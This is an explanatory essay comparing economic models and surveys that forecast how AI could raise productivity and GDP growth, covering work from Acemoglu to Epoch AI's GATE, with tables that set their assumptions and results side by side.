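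Combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and one paper puts it at $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. In the paper's model, the most profitable amount of capital in the AI sector is proportional to the sector's productivity. A jump in productivity leaves companies with far too little capital, so they invest heavily for several years to catch up. In this model, the 2027 figure is consistent with AI-sector productivity having jumped to about 2.7 times its old level.

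That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then consider a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size each year for two years. In the most extreme case, the gain is 58 points according to the abstract but about 40 according to the introduction.

Even the 5-point gain is far above the continuation scenario, in which income after four years is still within a tenth of a percent of the trend. The Moore's-Law scenario gives a gain of about 11 percent in its first four years. If the technology companies are investing sensibly, they must expect much more than a continuation of past automation.

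They could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter assume that the last dollar invested just breaks even, but a company may build a data center to take customers from a rival, which can be profitable without adding much to GDP. The spending totals are worldwide and include things like Amazon's warehouses. The 2027 total, which determines the size of the jump, is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, because none of the five companies had issued formal guidance for that year.

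Much larger sums may follow. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects investment averaging 3.6 percent of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. Spending on that scale would show how confident investors were, but investment could also understate AI's effect on growth. The Economic Policy Institute notes that AI could greatly raise productivity and still fail to make much profit. If competition passed most of the gains on to customers, for example, companies might cut back on data centers just as AI was starting to raise growth.

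## Models that give faster or smaller effects

Technology companies are investing as if AI will do much more than continue past automation, while many economists expect it to do much less. Published forecasts range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 30 percent. Most of the models behind these forecasts, like Jones and Tonetti's, treat production as a set of tasks, some of which machines take over. The models differ mainly in how many tasks machines take over, how soon, and how fast the economy can build more machines.

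### Adding up cost savings

The MIT economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reaches one of the smallest estimates with a calculation short enough to do by hand. Under Hulten's theorem, when an activity becomes cheaper, the whole economy's productivity rises by roughly the percentage saving times the activity's share of GDP. A 10 percent saving on an activity that makes up 2 percent of GDP therefore raises productivity by about 0.2 percent.

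Cunningham lists the inputs from Acemoglu's April 2024 draft. AI could affect about 20 percent of US tasks, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost of each automated task and about 15 percent of its total cost, which implies that labor is a little under 60 percent of total cost. The gain in TFP is 0.046 × 0.154, or 0.71 percent over ten years, which is 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the total to 0.53 percent, because early studies measured AI on tasks that are easy to learn and later gains would have to come from harder ones.

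The elasticity of substitution, σ, hardly matters in this calculation. Weak links hold back growth when some tasks become far cheaper than others, and a 15 percent saving is too small to create that gap. The estimate is low because AI affects so few tasks.

Those inputs now look dated, since the 20 percent comes from a 2023 study of what language models could help with and the 23 percent from a 2024 study of computer vision. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more broadly that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. The formula counts only savings on existing work, so it omits new products and faster research.

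In their reply to Acemoglu, *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use his formula with their own reading of the evidence for each input. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, almost ten times his. That estimate doesn't require extraordinary assumptions. If AI could help with 60 percent of tasks, firms used it for half of those, and it saved 40 percent of labor costs where they used it, TFP would rise by about 6.8 percent over ten years.

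Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with earlier technologies. A boost like the one digital technology gave the United States around 2000 would add 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and one like the boost electricity gave Europe in the 1920s would add 1.3 points. The comparison is weak on timing because they start the boost in 2024, whereas electricity had its largest effects on productivity decades after the first power stations.

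In *Machines of Mind* (2023), Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that their work is 60 percent of the economy. With these even larger inputs, the formula gives a gain of 18 percent (0.30 × 0.60) over ten years, about 25 times Acemoglu's total.

Several official forecasts are close to Acemoglu's but give it little independent support. An IMF paper that projects gains of 0.2 points a year for Europe uses the same three inputs. A European Central Bank estimate of about 0.3 points uses Acemoglu's framework, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of 0.15 points uses the 23 percent figure.

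### When the pace of AI is an assumption

Charles Jones also co-wrote a model in which US growth could exceed 15 percent by 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, considers only cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which make up 62 percent of US employment. The model leaves out robots, which is largely why it stops at 2030.

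At its center is a version of Acemoglu's multiplication:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

Here s_L is labor's share of income, 60 percent. The share of human work that AI can affect, measured by pay, is m, and d is the fraction of that work that people or firms actually do with AI. The last term, a, is the productivity gain on that work, in logarithms. The three scenarios use different values for 2030:

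| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Fraction of that work done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Part that AI does alone | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7 percent | 3.1 percent | 13.4 percent |
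| Capital above the no-AI path | 2.3 percent | 13.8 percent | 56.3 percent |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6 percent | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |

The modest scenario uses Acemoglu's estimate over a shorter period. AI does 4 percent of human work, and TFP rises by 0.7 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of human work, and the gain on that work, measured in logarithms, is almost three times as large. Together these differences make the formula's result 20 times as large.

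Jones co-authored both this paper and the much slower continuation scenario. The results differ because the two treat the pace of automation differently. Jones and Tonetti infer it from decades of data. Korinek and colleagues measure only the starting point, in mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14 percent of human work and did about a tenth of that. They base those figures on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and on Census surveys of firms. They assume the 2030 values and connect the two dates with smooth curves.

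In the extreme scenario, AI working alone does 27 percent of the work that humans do today by 2030. Starting from mid-2026, that is an automation rate of about 8.6 percent a year, five times the rate that Jones and Tonetti measured for private business and twice the computer industry's. The comparison is rough because Jones and Tonetti count every task equally instead of weighting tasks by pay.

The gains also arrive sooner than in Jones and Tonetti's model, where a firm automates a task when a machine and a person cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI is much cheaper than a person when it takes over. In their extreme scenario, the cost of the work falls by 55 percent at once, before any change in wages or the price of capital.

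The difference in σ explains very little of the contrast. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and lowering it to Jones and Tonetti's March value of 0.3 would reduce the extreme scenario's TFP gain only from about 13 to 12 percent. Faster research explains even less. It adds 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, partly because ideas take decades to accumulate and partly because better ideas don't improve AI in this model.

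The least believable part of the extreme scenario is the supply of capital. TFP rises by 13 percent and GDP by 32 percent, and extra machines, buildings and software account for most of the difference. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. They acknowledge that the scenario needs more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but argue that investors around the world can finance computing equipment and that companies can build it in a year or two.

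Without AI, capital in their model is worth 3.5 years of output. Having 56 percent more means adding capital worth two years of GDP, nearly all of it between mid-2026 and 2030. That takes more than half of a normal year's GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment. The substantial scenario needs about 12 percent of GDP a year and the modest one about 1.5 percent. Furman puts the current data-center boom at 1.3 percent of GDP above the earlier trend, close to the modest figure.

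In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the GDP gain falls from 32 to 21 percent if capital is harder to expand, with a 1 percent higher rental price bringing only 1 percent more capital. Average wages then end up 9 percent below the no-AI path instead of 10 percent above it. If capital is unlimited at an unchanged price, the GDP gain is 43 percent. Even a 21 percent gain is very large for 2030, so the assumed pace of AI matters more than the assumed supply of capital.

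These scenarios would be much easier to tell apart than Jones and Tonetti's three endings. Almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. If GDP growth typically varies by 2 points from year to year, one or two years at 5.4 percent would be enough to tell the substantial scenario from 2 percent growth.

### When machines can make more machines

Once machines can do every task, growth depends on how quickly they can produce more machines. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for a calculator published by Coefficient Giving, writes this as

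$$g = s\,q - \delta$$

where g is growth, s is the share of output that the economy invests, q is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and δ is the fraction of machines that wears out each year.

The 18 percent growth rate often cited in discussions of advanced AI comes from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, tasks differ in how much computation they require, and AI can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. If there is no limit to how much computation a task can require, people always keep some tasks. In two other scenarios there is a limit, and AI reaches it after either 20 years or five, becoming artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all the work people do. Growth rises to about 18 percent a year, and wages fall by about 85 percent in the 20-year case, because people then compete directly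 with plentiful machines.

Korinek and Suh assume that a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year and that 10 percent of machines wear out each year. Households in the model respond to the high returns by investing 56 percent of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18, or 18 percent a year. The speed of AI progress determines when the economy reaches this rate, but not the rate itself.

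If households invested only 20 percent of output, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the same machines would produce no growth at all, since new ones would only replace those that wore out. The output of each machine matters just as much. Korinek and Suh's equation for household saving gives long-run growth of

$$g = \frac{q - 0.04 - 0.10}{2}$$

where 0.04 measures people's impatience, 0.10 is wear, and the 2 reflects how strongly they prefer steady consumption. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital is initially worth 2.5 years of output, which corresponds to a q of 0.4. In the model by Korinek and colleagues it is worth 3.5 years, a q of about 0.29. Those values would give growth of 13 and 7 percent. Nobody knows q for an automated economy that would have to include its own mines, power stations and robot factories, and Latham-Proença doesn't try to estimate it. Shortages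 of land, energy or raw materials could also lower growth.

Latham-Proença uses the 18 percent as a benchmark for full automation and estimates growth under partial automation with a calculator that draws a smooth curve from today's 2 percent growth to 18 percent. Growth reaches 7.7 percent if machines take over half of the tasks people now do, and 12.1 percent if they take over three quarters. For the central case, Latham-Proença assumes full automation over 15 years, reasoning that software could change within a few years while factories, power supply and regulation take roughly another decade.

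The middle of this curve is an approximation that the note doesn't derive from the model. The note also treats growth as depending on how many tasks machines have taken over, while in Jones and Tonetti's model it depends on how fast machines take over more tasks, so the boost ends when automation stops. Latham-Proença acknowledges that growth might not stay high if people keep some tasks.

### When computing power sets the pace

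In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, the speed of automation depends on how much people invest in chips, data centers, and research into better hardware and algorithms. Training AI with more computing power lets it do more kinds of tasks. Computing power not used for training runs "digital workers" that do those tasks alongside people, and part of what they produce pays for more computing power.

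*GATE* (2025) models investment as the choice of a hypothetical planner with perfect foresight, who aims to give people the best lifetime consumption. It uses a planner to avoid guessing how AI markets will work. The planner starts investing heavily long before AI produces much, because automating nearly all work would be so valuable.

The default settings give world growth of 23 percent in 2027. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can pass 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

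Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely, and they test three frictions that could slow growth. Companies might invest too little because others benefit from their research. Investors might be unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. Displaced workers might never move to other tasks, which would make the remaining human work scarcer. With all three frictions, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

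GATE can produce fast growth while people still do most tasks, but this depends on a fairly high σ as well as on rapid automation. Its default corresponds to a σ of about 0.6 in the usual notation, twice Jones and Tonetti's March value. As a rough guide, if tasks that earn 30 percent of income became infinitely productive, output would rise by 71 percent at a σ of 0.6 and by 17 percent at 0.3. Spread over three years, those gains would amount to growth of about 20 and 5 percent a year.

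The model fails most clearly in predicting investment. It implies that the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, while the five large technology companies spent $381 billion on all their capital projects that year. Adding the first two frictions lowers the model's figure only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but admit they can't fully explain the gap.

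One reason for the gap is probably that GATE assumes digital workers can replace people at any task, even though they have no bodies. Plumbing and nursing would need robots, which take time and money to build. Epoch AI lists this among the model's limitations, along with one that has the opposite effect, the omission of progress in every technology other than AI. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the lead author, as saying he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

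Other models make research itself the main source of acceleration, as Davidson and colleagues do with their linked research sectors.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters expect much less growth than the fast models produce. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy organizations, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average.

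They asked for forecasts of US GDP growth overall and under three scenarios for AI. In the "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI provides it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent, and slow progress 39 percent.

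The median forecasts of average yearly growth were:

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI specialists | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

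Most government and private forecasters expected GDP growth of only about 2 percent in the late 2020s. Economists most often explained the small effect of AI by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

More surprisingly, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s under rapid progress. By then, machines would have been able to do most human work at a competitive cost for more than 15 years. On Latham-Proença's curve, growth is 3.5 percent when machines have taken over only about 16 percent of today's human tasks. Economists must either expect firms to leave most of AI's abilities unused for decades or think that automation raises growth much less than the curve implies.

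They aren't confident in this forecast. In the same scenario, the median economist gives a 10 percent chance that growth will be above 7 percent and the same chance that it will be below 1 percent. Some of the AI specialists forecast growth well above 10 percent.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and kept 121 in the final group, so the sample is small. The economists who took part were younger and more likely to be European than those invited, but adjusting for this made little difference. The survey closed before most of the AI progress of 2026, so the same people might now consider rapid progress more likely.

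### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

The cost-saving models give different results almost entirely because their inputs differ. Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, and Korinek and colleagues multiply much the same quantities and get TFP gains from under 1 percent to more than 13 percent. Someone who accepted the extreme scenario's inputs would have little reason to reject its productivity gain but could still dispute the extra capital.

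The pace of automation also explains much of the gap between Jones and Tonetti's model and the faster ones. At the historical rate, machines would take 41 years to halve the number of tasks people do. With σ at 0.3, income would rise 2.7-fold over that period, or about 2.4 percent a year. If AI halved the number of tasks in 15 years, income would grow 6.6 percent a year, with σ and the weak links unchanged.

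The forecasts Cunningham collected differ somewhat less than they appear to, because they use different measures. Acemoglu's 0.07 is an addition to yearly TFP growth, while Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is total GDP growth.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in long-run forecasts among the experts they surveyed came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham, however, has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress.

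That result may overstate the role of economics. The scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for around 2050. Two economists who assume rapid progress until 2030 can still disagree about what AI will be able to do over the following 20 years, and this would appear in the survey as a disagreement about economic effects. The result is most convincing for beliefs about adoption, which economists named as the main obstacle.

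A second survey suggests the economic model matters too. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults for their expectations about AI, including its future abilities, how widely people would use it at work and how much time it would save. Then they ran each complete set of answers through their model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path in 2030, which implies average growth of about 3.6 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly for the same years, the median answer was 2.4 percent.

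The surveys used different samples, and AI improved between them, so part of the gap may be a real change in opinion. Only 3,259 of the adults answered all the questions the model needed. Still, most people have probably never worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for GDP, and their direct growth forecasts may mostly reflect past growth.

### The models compared

The last column gives yearly growth of GDP unless it names another measure. Jones and Tonetti's results are from the March 2026 draft.

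| Model | What machines take over | How fast | σ | How capital expands | What comes from data | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6 percent of tasks | Within ten years | Matters little | Not needed for TFP | Exposure to AI and cost savings | TFP: 0.07 points extra |
| Aghion and Bunel | A larger share, by the same formula | Within ten years | Matters little | Not needed for TFP | The same inputs, from other studies | TFP: 0.68 points extra |
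| Jones and Tonetti, continuation | Potentially any task | 1.7 percent of human tasks a year at first | 0.3 | 20 percent of output invested | US private business since 1950 | Per person: 2.0 percent, rising to 2.5 by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, Moore's Law | Potentially any task | About twice as fast at first | 0.3 | 20 percent of output invested | Machine progress in the computer industry | Per person: 4.2 percent, rising to 9.6 after 20 years |
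| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios | Cognitive work only; AI helps with or does 4, 12 or 30 percent of all human work | By 2030, by assumption | 0.5 | 3 percent more for each 1 percent rise in its rental price | AI use in mid-2026 and the US labor market | 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent in 2030 |
| Latham-Proença | 50, 75 or 100 percent of today's human tasks | 15 years, by assumption | 1 | Included in the 18 percent benchmark | Today's growth rate | 7.7, 12.1 or 18 percent |
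| Korinek and Suh, AGI | All tasks | 20 or 5 years, by assumption | Below 1 | 56 percent of output invested in the long run | Long-run growth rests on chosen values | About 18 percent |
| Epoch AI, default | Any task, given enough computing power | Depends on investment in AI | About 0.6 | A planner chooses; a quarter of world output goes to AI at once | Computing trends and expert opinion | World: 23 percent in 2027 |
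| Epoch AI, three frictions | Any task, given enough computing power | Slower, because of lower investment | About 0.6 | A planner invests less in AI | Computing trends and expert opinion | World: 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks |
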